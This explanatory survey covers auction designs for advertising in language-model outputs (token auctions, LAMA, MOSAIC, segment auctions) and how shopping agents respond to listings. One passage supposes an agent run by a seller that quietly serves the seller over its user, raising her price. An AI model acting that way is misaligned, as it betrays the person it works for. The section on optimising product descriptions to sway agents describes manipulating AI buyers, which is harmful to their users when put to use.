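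Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary language may discourage manipulation because profitable lies are hard even to define in it. That may be true of a long description of someone's tastes, but Cecilia's agent began by asking for her maximum bid, and she could have understated it.

The course simulations avoid the problem by giving every course unlimited seats. Each student gets the schedule that the system predicts they would like best, so lying can't help. At a real business school, students compete for seats, and a student might gain by exaggerating. In the matching experiments, the agent receives the true list from the researchers, so there is no principal who could lie.

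The third problem is that an agent may have aims other than its user's. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) distinguishes agents that know too little about their users from agents that depart from what users want because of their developers' design choices. All three studies instruct the agent to serve its principal. Hoshino and colleagues show that models usually pursue that goal competently, but their results don't show what models would do if the company running them preferred a different result.

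Such a company could charge Cecilia more without making the agent lie about anything she had said. If the seller ran her agent and changed the discount on guesses from 0.75 to 1, a bundle that the agent correctly guessed was worth $720 to her would cost $720 instead of $540. She would have answered the same questions and received the same bundle, and the price would still be no more than she was willing to pay.

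## The token auction: advertisers' models bid on each word

In the auctions described so far, what is being sold exists before the bidding starts. When a language model writes the ad, an auction can also determine the wording. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction in which several advertisers' models write one text together. A higher bid gives an advertiser more influence over each word.

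In their example, an airline and a hotel both want to advertise trips to Hawaii. The simplest auction would give the ad space to the highest bidder, who would fill it with its own ad. But a language model can write one sentence that promotes both the flight and the hotel. The auction then has to determine how prominent each brand is and how much each advertiser pays.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities are its *next-token distribution*. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end.

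The token auction changes this process as follows:

1. Each advertiser i has its own model, which supplies a next-token distribution pᵢ for the text so far.
2. Each advertiser also submits a single number, its bid bᵢ.
3. The mechanism combines the bids and the distributions into one distribution, q(b, p).
4. The mechanism draws the next token from q, charges the advertisers and returns to step 1 with the longer text.

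Suppose only two tokens can come next, "fly" and "stay". The airline's distribution is p₁ = (0.8, 0.2) and it bids 3 cents. The hotel's is p₂ = (0.2, 0.8) and it bids 1 cent. If the mechanism weights each distribution by the advertiser's bid, the probability of "fly" is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.65, so the combined distribution is q = (0.65, 0.35).

In a conventional auction, each advertiser would report a value for every possible outcome. Dütting and colleagues consider that unrealistic here, because each outcome is a probability distribution over a large vocabulary. A language model can supply the distribution it would use, but it doesn't assign a value to all the others.

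### Preferences with gaps

An advertiser's distribution therefore shows its favourite outcome but not how it ranks the rest. Suppose its favourite is (0.6, 0.4). It might prefer (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) because the first is closer to its favourite, or it might prefer the second because that gives more probability to the token it likes. Dütting and colleagues use a *partial order*, which leaves such pairs unranked. They do assume that the advertiser prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), since both give the first token too much probability and (0.7, 0.3) does so by less. In general, they assume that an advertiser prefers one distribution to another if, for every token, the first differs from the favourite in the same direction as the second and by no more.

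Dütting and colleagues then set two requirements. First, of two possible bids by the same advertiser, the one that costs more must give it the better distribution. Otherwise the advertiser could get a better text for less money by changing its bid. Second, if one bid gives an advertiser a better distribution than another against some set of rival bids, it must never give a worse one against any other set.

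They prove that any mechanism meeting both requirements is equivalent to one with *monotone* aggregation, in which raising a bid never moves the distribution away from what the advertiser wants. Payments are numbers, so any two can be compared. If payments always follow preferences, the advertiser must therefore be able to rank all the distributions it can reach by changing its bid, even though it can't rank every possible distribution. The second requirement keeps that ranking the same whatever the rivals bid. The designer can then renumber the bids so that higher numbers lead to better distributions for the advertiser, without changing any text or payment.

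The bid-weighted average is monotone. As the airline's bid increases from zero, the probability of "fly" rises from 0.2 towards 0.8 without exceeding it.

### Paying for the words that a bid changes

The winner of a second-price auction pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The token auction applies the same idea to each token. The mechanism draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "fly" if the number is at most 0.65. An advertiser pays only if its bid changed the word.

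| Random number | Token | Airline pays | Hotel pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | "fly" | Nothing, since "fly" would have appeared anyway | Nothing |
| 0.20 to 0.65 | "fly" | The lowest bid that would have produced "fly" | Nothing |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | "stay" | Nothing | The lowest bid that would have produced "stay" |
| Above 0.80 | "stay" | Nothing | Nothing, since "stay" would have appeared anyway |

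If the random number is 0.5, for example, the airline pays 1 cent, because at a bid of 1 cent the probability of "fly" would have been 0.5. On average, the airline pays 0.38 cents for this token and the hotel pays 0.07 cents.

For any number of tokens, let D(x) be the distance between an advertiser's favourite distribution and the one it gets by bidding x, calculated as half the sum of the differences in probability. The advertiser's expected payment is

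∫₀ᵇ [D(x) − D(b)] dx,

where b is its actual bid. For the airline, D(x) = 0.6/(1 + x), and the payment is 0.6 × ln 4 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.38. (The original paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would make every payment negative. Novikov gives the formula with the sign corrected.)

Dütting and colleagues prove that every monotone rule allows payments of this kind. With three or more tokens, however, a single random draw can't always provide such a threshold for every advertiser. The expected payments are still well defined, but the auctioneer may be unable to use the same draw to show each advertiser that it paid only for a word it had changed.

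### Two ways to combine distributions

The bid-weighted average can be derived from the way developers train language models. Training reduces a measure of mismatch called the *KL divergence*, which for distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t)/q(t)),

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A natural goal is to choose the q that makes the total mismatch with the advertisers' distributions, weighted by their bids, as small as possible. Since KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are different numbers, there are two versions of this goal.

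The first version minimises Σ bᵢ × KL(pᵢ‖q). The only part of this that depends on q is −Σ [Σ bᵢpᵢ(t)] × ln q(t), which is smallest when q(t) is proportional to the expression in square brackets. The result is the *linear rule*,

q(t) = Σ bᵢpᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ.

This is the distribution that would come from training one model on all the advertisers' data, with each advertiser's data weighted by its bid.

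The second version minimises Σ bᵢ × KL(q‖pᵢ). Collecting the terms shows that the best q is a weighted geometric mean, in which q(t) is proportional to the product of the pᵢ(t), each raised to the power of advertiser i's share of the total bids. This *log-linear rule* corresponds to fine-tuning one model on a bid-weighted average of the advertisers' reward functions. In the airline example, it makes "fly" exactly twice as likely as "stay", so q is about (0.67, 0.33).

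The linear rule is equivalent to picking one advertiser at random, with probability proportional to its bid, and using its model to generate the next token. Only one model therefore has to run for each token, although calculating the payments requires all of them. The log-linear rule favours tokens to which every model gives a fairly high probability.

The log-linear rule isn't monotone. Suppose two advertisers prefer the distributions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) over three tokens. If their bids are equal, the log-linear rule gives the first token a probability of 5/9, although both advertisers prefer 1/2. So when one advertiser raises its bid from zero to match its rival's, the probabilities of the other two tokens move closer to the ones it prefers, but the probability of the first token moves further away. The change therefore doesn't count as an improvement under the partial order,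 and the theorem about payments doesn't apply.

### Ads for Hawaii

Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a customised version of Bard, then Google's chatbot. They used the same model for both advertisers, with a different prompt for each. One prompt was for a one-sentence ad for a flight to Hawaii with the fictitious Alpha Airlines, and the other was for a holiday at the fictitious Beta Resort.

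The ads changed with the bids roughly as intended. Under the linear rule, the ad named both brands at every setting where the airline's bid was between 40 and 75 percent of the total. Under the log-linear rule, it named both only at 45 and 50 percent. At all other settings, it named only the higher bidder.

A second test used two competitors, Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel. Under the log-linear rule, the text switched cleanly from advertising one to advertising the other. Under the linear rule, it advertised the nonexistent "Gamma Resort" when the bids were equal and "Beta Hotel", also nonexistent, when Gamma's bid was 45 percent of the total. At 40 percent it advertised Gamma Hotel, although Beta had bid more. Because the process is random and the paper shows one text per setting, readers cannot tell how common such results are.

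Dütting and colleagues expect further training to fix the mixed-up names. Several of the ads also contain offers that were in neither prompt, such as 20 percent off all flights, a week at the resort for $1,000 and a free fourth night, but they don't discuss this problem. Real advertisers would be unlikely to pay for those words. The demonstration covers only the wording of the ads, so it provides no evidence about payments or how advertisers would bid.

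### What the guarantee covers

Under the theorem, a higher bid buys an advertiser a better distribution at a higher price, but the theorem doesn't determine how much to bid. In an ordinary second-price auction, the right bid is the bidder's value, but a partial order only ranks distributions and doesn't assign them monetary values.

Some advertisers do have a best bid that doesn't depend on the other bids. Suppose the airline loses 0.03 cents for each percentage point by which the probability of "fly" falls below 80 percent. Each extra point has its own price, and a bid of 3 cents buys exactly the points that cost less than they are worth, whatever the hotel bids. If the loss grew with the square of the shortfall instead, the airline's best bid would depend on the hotel's. Both kinds of loss satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

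A bigger gap is that advertisers report both a bid and a model to the mechanism, but the theorem covers only the bid. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer already knows each advertiser's true model. The next table shows what can happen if the airline supplies a distorted distribution while the hotel behaves as before.

| Airline's distribution | Airline's bid | Resulting probability of "fly" | Airline's expected payment |
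|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2), which is true | 3 cents | 65% | 0.38 cents |
| (1, 0) | 1.29 cents | 65% | 0.21 cents |
| (1, 0) | 3 cents | 80% | 0.51 cents |

By falsely reporting that it wants "fly" every time, the airline can get the same probabilities for a little over half the price. It would have to know the hotel's bid and distribution to hit 65 percent exactly. But if it keeps its 3-cent bid, the false report gives it exactly the mix it wants, which no honest report could do while the hotel was bidding. It pays 0.13 cents more than before and avoids a loss of 0.45 cents.

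The log-linear rule can be distorted in a different way. If the hotel claims that its probability of "fly" is one in a million, the overall probability of "fly" falls from 67 percent to about 8 percent, even though the hotel has only a quarter of the total bids. Under the linear rule, the same claim would lower it only from 65 to 60 percent.

Dütting and colleagues argue that advertisers couldn't exploit this in practice, because nobody can predict how changing one token's probability will affect the finished text. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument. The argument is fair for fine adjustments to individual tokens, but advertisers have cruder options. In the Hawaii demonstration, each advertiser's model was just Bard with a prompt, so an advertiser could exaggerate by writing a pushier one. *Truthful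 Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) describes the auction as easy to manipulate once advertisers can misreport their models. The platform could prevent misreporting by running all the models itself, but it would then decide how hard each one promotes its brand.

### Good tokens and bad sentences

Even an honest advertiser may pay for a text it doesn't want. Soumalias and colleagues imagine an airline that pays for a sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii up to the words "book via", then loses the auction for the next token, which would have been its name. A single "not" could do similar damage. Economists call this the *exposure problem*, which also occurs when someone bids separately for several related items and wins only some of them. Soumalias and colleagues add that an advertiser's bill grows with the length of the text,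 though a longer ad isn't necessarily worth more.

Dütting and colleagues justify bidding on single tokens partly by saying that language models don't plan ahead. That argument is weaker now that many models write out a plan before they answer, as the bidders in the laboratory auctions did. Even if a model doesn't plan ahead, the advertiser using it cares about the finished ad.

Mixing distributions one token at a time also gives a different result from mixing whole texts. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model defines probabilities for complete strings, so a proper combination of several models has to work on strings. Calculating that combination exactly is usually infeasible, so they propose an approximation. Their method also handles models that divide text into different tokens, whereas the token auction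 needs all the advertisers' models to share one vocabulary.

The linear rule makes mistakes like "Gamma Resort" much more likely than mixing whole texts would. Suppose two hotels, Gamma and Beta, have equal bids, and each hotel's model starts with its own brand name 90 percent of the time and with the rival's name otherwise. Once the text contains "Gamma", Beta's model still has a 50 percent chance of writing the next token under the linear rule, and it may well write "Resort". A mechanism that mixed whole texts would reduce that chance to 10 percent, because Gamma's model was nine times as likely to have written "Gamma".

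### Bidding on how the text will end

Later work has kept some parts of the token auction and dropped others. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) criticizes the amount of communication needed to bid on every token and suggests bidding on the finished output instead. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) runs a separate auction for each segment, which can be a token, a sentence or a paragraph. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) combines people's opinions token by token, without bids or payments. *AdSteer* (2026) works an ad into an answer by raising or lowering the probability of individual tokens, and a control program decides when the steering starts and stops.

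The most direct response came in August 2026. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, keep the token-by-token format but have advertisers report what the finished text would be worth. Their mechanism, the Latent Advertiser Mixture Auction (LAMA), writes ads into a chatbot's answer and ends with one winner, who gets a link. It works like this:

1. For every possible next token, each advertiser reports a *continuation value*. This is the value of winning with the best text that could still follow, minus a penalty for departing from the chatbot's ordinary answer.
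2. The mechanism converts each advertiser's values into a next-token distribution. A token's probability is proportional to its probability in the ordinary answer times exp(V/β), where V is the continuation value and β sets the size of the penalty.
3. The mechanism picks an advertiser at random, using a set of weights, and draws the next token from that advertiser's distribution.
4. Advertisers whose distributions made that token likely gain weight, and the others lose it. The process then returns to step 1.
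5. When the text is complete, the mechanism uses the final weights to draw the winner, who is the only one to pay.

Step 4 makes the adjustment that the "Gamma Resort" example showed was needed. The payments address the exposure problem. In the basic version, an advertiser pays when a new token improves its prospects and gets money back when a token worsens them. In the version above, losers pay nothing, and the winner never pays more than the placement is worth to it, if the reports are accurate.

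Liu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy at every point in the text for an advertiser that has been honest up to then. Otherwise, an advertiser might wait for a favourable sentence and then change the values it reports. To prevent this, the mechanism requires the values reported for the next tokens to be consistent with the value reported one step earlier, which it can check by storing one number per advertiser. Unlike the 2023 theorem, this one covers everything the advertiser reports. The guarantee reduces efficiency slightly, by at most β × ln n with n advertisers.

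Few advertisers could calculate a continuation value for every possible token, so Liu and colleagues have the platform do it. The platform uses one shared model, trained on how well past ads performed, to report values for all the advertisers. Liu and colleagues compare this to auto-bidding. The arrangement creates the same conflict of interest, because the platform both reports the values and collects the payments.

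Liu and colleagues tested LAMA on 1,239 real search queries about exercise, holidays and cars, with three advertisers for each topic. A prediction model scored each ad's value from 0 to 1. The strongest alternative generated each advertiser's preferred answer in full and then held a second-price auction.

| | LAMA | Full answers, then a second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ad to the winner | 0.857 | 0.825 |
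| Platform's revenue | 0.831 | 0.750 |
| What the winner keeps | 0.026 | 0.075 |
| Quality score of the answer | 66.5 | 65.6 |

LAMA created slightly more value than the simpler auction, but it left advertisers worse off because the platform took 97 percent of the value instead of 91 percent. The quality scores are hard to interpret because they include how natural and accurate the ads are. Answers without ads scored only about 53, but that probably doesn't mean users would like them less.

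To test whether honesty was the best strategy, Liu and colleagues raised or lowered one advertiser's reported value in each topic by up to 0.3. The advertiser's true payoff was highest when its report was left unchanged, as the theorem predicts. They didn't test misreported preferences among tokens, which were the weak point of the original auction.

LAMA is also slow. With three advertisers, an answer took 3.5 to 3.9 times as long as an ordinary one, because the system has to run a model for each advertiser at every token. So a platform would have to choose a few advertisers before the auction began.

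Another problem is that an advertiser can be mentioned for free, because only the winner pays. In a sample answer about beach holidays, the second sentence names the travel site Expedia as a source of recommendations, but Expedia pays nothing. Tripadvisor, mentioned near the end, wins the link and pays for it. The proof assumes that an advertiser gets no value unless it wins. If a free mention is worth something, an advertiser might do better with a report that gets its name into the answer but lets another advertiser win the link and pay for it.

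## Auctions for advertising written into an answer

LAMA and the original token auction give advertisers influence over each word. Other designs sell influence over a whole answer or over a segment of it, such as a sentence.

An ad below an answer, as in ChatGPT, occupies a slot, and an advertiser can decide what a click on it is worth. An ad inside the answer has no fixed slot. A hotel, for example, gains more from a sentence that recommends it than from a place in a list of six, and less if the next sentence names a cheaper rival. All the advertisers share one text, and its value to them depends on the user, who doesn't bid. In simulations in *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an ad system trained on predicted clicks earned 55 percent less when the predictor couldn't see the answer around the ad.

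### Choosing among finished answers

Soumalias and colleagues, who criticised the token auction for leaving advertisers with half an ad, proposed an alternative called MOSAIC. Each advertiser i puts a value rᵢ(y) on each complete answer y. The platform looks for the probability distribution π over answers that maximises

expected Σ rᵢ(y) − τ × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the ordinary model without ads. The KL term, which measures how far the answers depart from that model's, represents the user. A higher τ makes departures more costly. The best distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(Σ rᵢ(y)/τ).

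Sampling from this distribution directly would mean training a new model for each query, so MOSAIC approximates it:

1. A model that has read short descriptions of the advertisers writes a number of candidate answers, such as 20.
2. Each advertiser reports its value for each candidate.
3. The platform draws one candidate, with probabilities proportional to exp(Σ rᵢ(y)/τ) × π_ref(y)/π_gen(y). Here π_gen(y) is the probability that the model in step 1 would write y, so the ratio corrects for that model's habit of naming advertisers.
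4. The platform charges the advertisers.

Suppose an airline is the only advertiser and values being named in an answer at $1. The platform chooses between an answer that names the airline and a plain one that doesn't. Without the airline's report, it would pick the plain answer 90 percent of the time. If τ is 25 cents and the airline reports that value truthfully, the weights become 0.9 for the plain answer and 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46 for the other, so the platform names the airline 86 percent of the time.

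The payment leaves an honest advertiser with an expected payoff of

τ × ln Σ qⱼ exp(rᵢ(yⱼ)/τ),

where qⱼ is the probability of candidate j if the advertiser took no part. For the airline this is 0.25 × ln 6.36, or 46 cents, so it pays 40 cents.

| Value the airline reports | Chance of a mention | Payment | Airline's true expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 45% | 10 cents | 35 cents |
| $1.00 | 86% | 40 cents | 46 cents |
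| $2.00 | Almost 100% | 57 cents | 43 cents |

If the airline exaggerates its value to $2, its chance of a mention rises by 14 percentage points, which is worth 14 cents to it, but its payment rises by 17 cents. The airline pays even without a rival bidder because its mention displaces the answer the user would have seen without ads. If the platform raised τ to $1, the chance of a mention would fall to 23 percent and the payment to 7 cents. Raising τ therefore keeps answers closer to the ad-free one but reduces the platform's revenue.

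Soumalias and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is a dominant strategy for any set of candidate answers, even a small or poor one. An honest advertiser can still lose money on a particular query, because the payment depends on the reports and not on which answer is drawn. The airline owes 40 cents even when the platform picks the plain answer.

The theorem also takes the candidates as given. Advertisers supply the descriptions used in step 1, and a more promotional description might produce more favourable candidates. Soumalias and colleagues say descriptions should be factual and easy to verify, but the payments don't enforce this.

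In 1,250 test runs with a Llama 2 model and two advertisers, MOSAIC without descriptions did not increase the advertisers' rewards, because the ordinary model hardly ever names a brand. With descriptions, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the estimated optimum. One sample answer, about learning an instrument online, says that a shop called InstaTune offers apps, software and games, but the shop's description mentioned only musical instruments and learning aids. MOSAIC penalises text that the ordinary model would be unlikely to write, whether or not it is true.

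### When the search misses the best answer

To guarantee that honest bidding is each advertiser's best strategy, a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction requires the platform to find the answer with the highest total value, but no platform can search all possible answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, use VCG even though their search for the best outcome is imperfect. Their platform sets how strongly each advertiser may steer the answers, and keeps those settings for the next hour or day. It estimates the total value of each setting by using language models to simulate the advertisers and the user. They calculate that if the chosen settings fall short of the best total by at most ε, no advertiser can gain more than ε by misreporting, and an honest one loses at most ε on average.

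Even a small ε can leave a strong incentive to lie. Suppose an airline's presence raises the total value from 95 to 100, so that its payoff under VCG is 5. An error of 5 is only 5 percent of the total, but it allows a gain from lying as large as the airline's whole payoff. Errors of about this relative size seem plausible, since in a simulated food court with two restaurants, the search methods reached average totals between 185 and 191 when they had plenty of computing power. MOSAIC avoids the problem because it matches its payments to whatever candidates it has.

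### Training the model to respond to bids

MOSAIC has to write and score many answers to use one. Zhao and colleagues, who work at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, instead train a model to read a list of ads and bids and write a single answer. Their objective resembles MOSAIC's, with each advertiser's bid times its expected clicks in place of a reported value:

Σ bᵢ × expected clicksᵢ − penalty for badly placed ads − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

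Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a predictor learns from users' clicks on the model's answers, using the whole answer as well as the ad as input. In the second, the model writes several answers to each query, and further training makes it more likely to write the ones that score best on predicted clicks, bids and penalties. The user's interests enter through the KL term, the penalty for excessive or badly formatted ads, and clicks, which count only in proportion to the bids.

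A payment that made honesty a dominant strategy exists in theory, but calculating it would require a sum over every answer the model might write. Zhao and colleagues charge each advertiser its own bid per click instead. An advertiser that wants profit should therefore bid less than its value v. When its best bid is neither zero nor the maximum allowed, that bid satisfies

b = v − β × A/V,

where A is its expected number of clicks and V is how much its clicks vary across the answers the model might write. If V is small, a higher bid buys few extra clicks, so the advertiser shades more.

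In the airline example, let β be 25 cents and suppose the user clicks whenever the answer names the airline. The airline's best bid is about 52 cents, which gets it mentioned 47 percent of the time and earns it 23 cents on average. The platform collects 25 cents, compared with 40 cents from an honest airline under MOSAIC.

Honest bidding works better for an advertiser that wants as many clicks as possible subject to a required return. If the airline wants $2 of value for each dollar it spends, it should bid 50 cents. That is the highest bid that meets the requirement, and a higher bid never brings fewer clicks. But the proof assumes the requirement must be met on every query, whereas auto-bidders usually have to meet a target only on average. Such an agent can often do better in a first-price auction by bidding just enough on each query.

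Both results assume a perfectly trained model. The model actually trained in simulations had at least learned the general pattern, since higher bids consistently brought more clicks after three rounds of training.

### Making ads compete with ordinary content

*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* represents the user's interests more visibly by letting *organic* content, such as a Wikipedia page, compete with ads. For each segment of the answer, the auction picks one ad or organic source, and the model writes the segment from it. An earlier segment auction, which Hajiaghayi and colleagues designed in 2024, chose only among ads, so every segment contained one.

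Let qᵢ be the relevance of ad i to the query, q₀ the relevance of the organic content, and f(q₀) the value that the platform assigns to using that content. An ad can take part only if its bid is at least f(q₀)/qᵢ. In a test about what to visit in Hawaii, q₀ was 0.80 and f(q₀) was 2 × 0.80^0.8 = 1.67, which gives these minimum bids:

| Ad | Relevance | Bid | Minimum bid | Can it take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
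| SunWing Airlines | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | Yes |
| TropicStay | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | Yes |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | No |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | No |

The auction then draws a source at random, using probabilities that maximise the total value to advertisers and the user, minus a penalty for departing from the sources' relative relevance. For the first sentence, the probabilities are about 35 percent each for the organic content and TropicStay, and 30 percent for SunWing.

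The payments make honest bidding a dominant strategy within a segment. SunWing bids 3 and pays about 2.71 per click, barely more than its minimum bid. The platform's choice of f therefore largely determines both the price and how well the auction protects the user. If the platform halved f, the minimum bids would halve too, and NovaSkin, a skin-care brand, could appear in an answer about sightseeing.

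An advertiser might still gain by planning for later segments. In one version, each ad can win only once per answer, so an advertiser might bid less for the first sentence if it expected a cheaper place in the third. Another version avoids this by using VCG to choose all the ads for an answer at once. The minimum bids leave so few ads that the platform can check every combination, so VCG's guarantee still holds.

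### Revenue, welfare and answer quality

Zhao and colleagues compared their model with MOSAIC on 3,000 simulated queries, using 100 real ads from an online shopping platform. Their model earned 171 per query, compared with 107 for MOSAIC. It also inserted fewer ads, 2.4 per answer instead of 3.3, and users clicked on 76 percent of them instead of 55 percent.

The revenue figures suggest that the trained model was good at choosing high-bidding ads and getting clicks on them, but they don't show what the platform would earn from real advertisers. The bids were random numbers from 1 to 100, and the comparison charged the full bid for every click under both methods. Profit-seeking advertisers who had to pay their full bid would bid less than a click was worth to them, and MOSAIC's own payment rule charges less than the reported value. A language model simulated the users in both training and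 testing, although Zhao and colleagues report that the method still worked when they changed the users' behaviour.

The main comparison doesn't score the usefulness of the answers separately, and clicks are a poor substitute. In one example, a simulated user asks for a coffee recipe for relaxing after yoga. The answer gives a recipe followed by praise for an imported coffee cup, which the user clicks on. The click raises the score whether the cup was a helpful suggestion or a distraction.

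The quality-preserving auction was compared with a different baseline, the 2024 segment auction. The next table covers the Hawaii test, in which answers were three sentences long. Revenue per answer is approximate because it is the product of the two columns before it.

| Version | Auction | Revenue per ad | Ads per answer | Revenue per answer | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads can repeat | Quality-preserving | 1.64 | 2.15 | 3.5 | 5.90 |
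| | 2024 auction | 1.13 | 3 | 3.4 | 5.00 |
| Ads can't repeat | Quality-preserving | 1.63 | 1.67 | 2.7 | 5.42 |
| | 2024 auction | 1.06 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.48 |
| One auction for the whole answer | Quality-preserving | 1.07 | 2 | 2.1 | 5.99 |
| | 2024 auction | 0.88 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.46 |

The paper emphasises revenue per ad, which is higher in all three versions tested. But the auction also shows fewer ads, and in two of the three versions, protecting the user reduces the platform's revenue per answer.

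The answers were better by the paper's measure, which is how similar they are in meaning to an answer without ads. The 2024 auction, for instance, produced a sentence about beaches and restaurants followed by one about protecting your skin with NovaSkin. The welfare figures are less informative because they include the value that the platform itself assigned to organic content.

All these tests used simulated users, and none of the papers reports a live deployment. Zhao and colleagues come closest, with a plan to retrain their model regularly on real clicks.

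### Bids that rise and fall together

Advertisers competing for a place in an answer all read the same conversation, so the values they put on that place are correlated. If a user needs boots for an upcoming trip to the Alps, every boot brand has reason to bid more. Sheng and Guo (2026), in *Beyond Independent Values*, designed an auction that makes money from this correlation. It sells one sponsored mention, and its objective does not account for the user.

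A high bid from one brand is evidence that the conversation is valuable to the others too, so the platform can charge the winner more with less risk of losing the sale. Suppose the platform expects one brand to value a mention at 45 cents and a second at 35 cents, and the two values have a correlation of 0.7. If the second brand bids 61 cents, the platform raises its estimate for the first from 45 to about 65 cents. Under Sheng and Guo's rule, the first brand then has to bid about 66 cents to win, compared with 63 cents if the platform ignored the correlation. Both figures exceed the second brand's bid because the auction requires a higher bid from a brand that the platform expects to have a high value.

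The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy even if the platform has estimated the correlation badly, though a bad estimate reduces the platform's revenue.

No public dataset of rival bids for the same conversation was available, so GPT-4o mini bid on behalf of outdoor brands. Each agent received a brand profile, the conversation and a signal about current demand, which all the brands shared and the platform couldn't see. In 3,600 test auctions between two brands, the new auction earned 37.8 cents on average. A second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price earned 35.6 cents. A version of the new auction that used the same estimates of the brands' values but ignored the correlation between those values earned 34.7 cents.

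The correlation between the two brands' bids for the same query depended heavily on the prompt. It was +0.78 when the agents got qualitative facts and judged the conversation for themselves, +0.41 when they got conversion figures but did not calculate step by step, and +0.06 when they got the figures and were told to calculate step by step. Calculation also pushed most bids close to zero. The median fell from 30 cents to 5, which left little room for the bids to vary with demand.

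The agents' bids moved together because they reacted to the same changes in the query and the demand signal, and the prompt determined the strength of the reaction. In the main experiment, the correlation between bids was +0.66. It disappeared once Sheng and Guo held both the query and the demand signal fixed, so the fact that the agents ran on the same model does not explain it alone.

An auction that accounts for correlation when it sets prices therefore depends on instructions that the platform doesn't write and may never see. Sheng and Guo repeated the experiment at full scale with the calculating agents. Their auction still earned 2.5 percent more than the version that ignored correlation, but 7 percent less than the second-price auction with a minimum price. When they instead estimated the correlation from the original bids and then shuffled the test bids to remove it, their auction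 earned 2.2 percent less than the version that ignored correlation. If many advertisers switched to a new bidding agent on the same day, a platform could face a similar loss until it updated its estimates.

The experiment also treats each bid as the true value of a mention to the brand, although changing the prompts alone lowered the typical bid from 30 cents to 5. At least one of those figures must be a poor estimate of that value. The auction rewards an agent for bidding its estimate honestly, whether or not the estimate is right.

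Advertisers also have less incentive to bid honestly when auctions are repeated, because the platform learns from past bids. An advertiser that had understated its earlier bids by 20 percent would raise its payoff in the next period by 37 percent, not counting what it lost by bidding low. If the platform averaged its new estimates equally with those from the previous period, the gain would fall to 17 percent.

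## Agents that shop and negotiate for users

In the auctions in the previous section, advertisers bid to influence what a person reads. If that person sends an agent to shop, another language model reads the ad, and the ad's value depends only on how it affects that model's choice.

### Eight products on a page

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock online store to measure what affects such choices. Each search shows two rows of four products, based on real Amazon listings for things like toothpaste and washing machines. The agent sees a screenshot and has to buy whatever would suit a typical person. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored" at random, so they could attribute differences in an agent's choices to these changes rather than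 to the products themselves.

In their statistical model, each product has a score U, and the agent picks product j with probability exp(Uⱼ)/Σ exp(Uₖ). A change that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds of being picked by exp(β). The table applies their estimates to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The last two rows are calculated from the estimates, with the other products held in place.

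| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the store | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Move to the top row with a "Sponsored" label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini all favoured products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, Claude the middle two columns and Gemini the two on the right. These effects largely persisted when the models were told to ignore position, and position still affected their choices when they received a ranked list of product data instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to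 favouring the top one. A seller could therefore lose sales because of a model update, even if its product and its rivals' products stayed the same.

The agents generally chose cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would, but they still made simple mistakes. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time.

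Sellers can also tailor their product descriptions to shopping agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description, using competitors' sales figures but inventing no features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most of the average gain came from a few large increases, such as 23.6 points for an iPhone cover with Gemini. In three quarters of the cases, the new description had no statistically significant effect. Only one seller rewrote its listing in each test, so the gains might shrink if every seller did.

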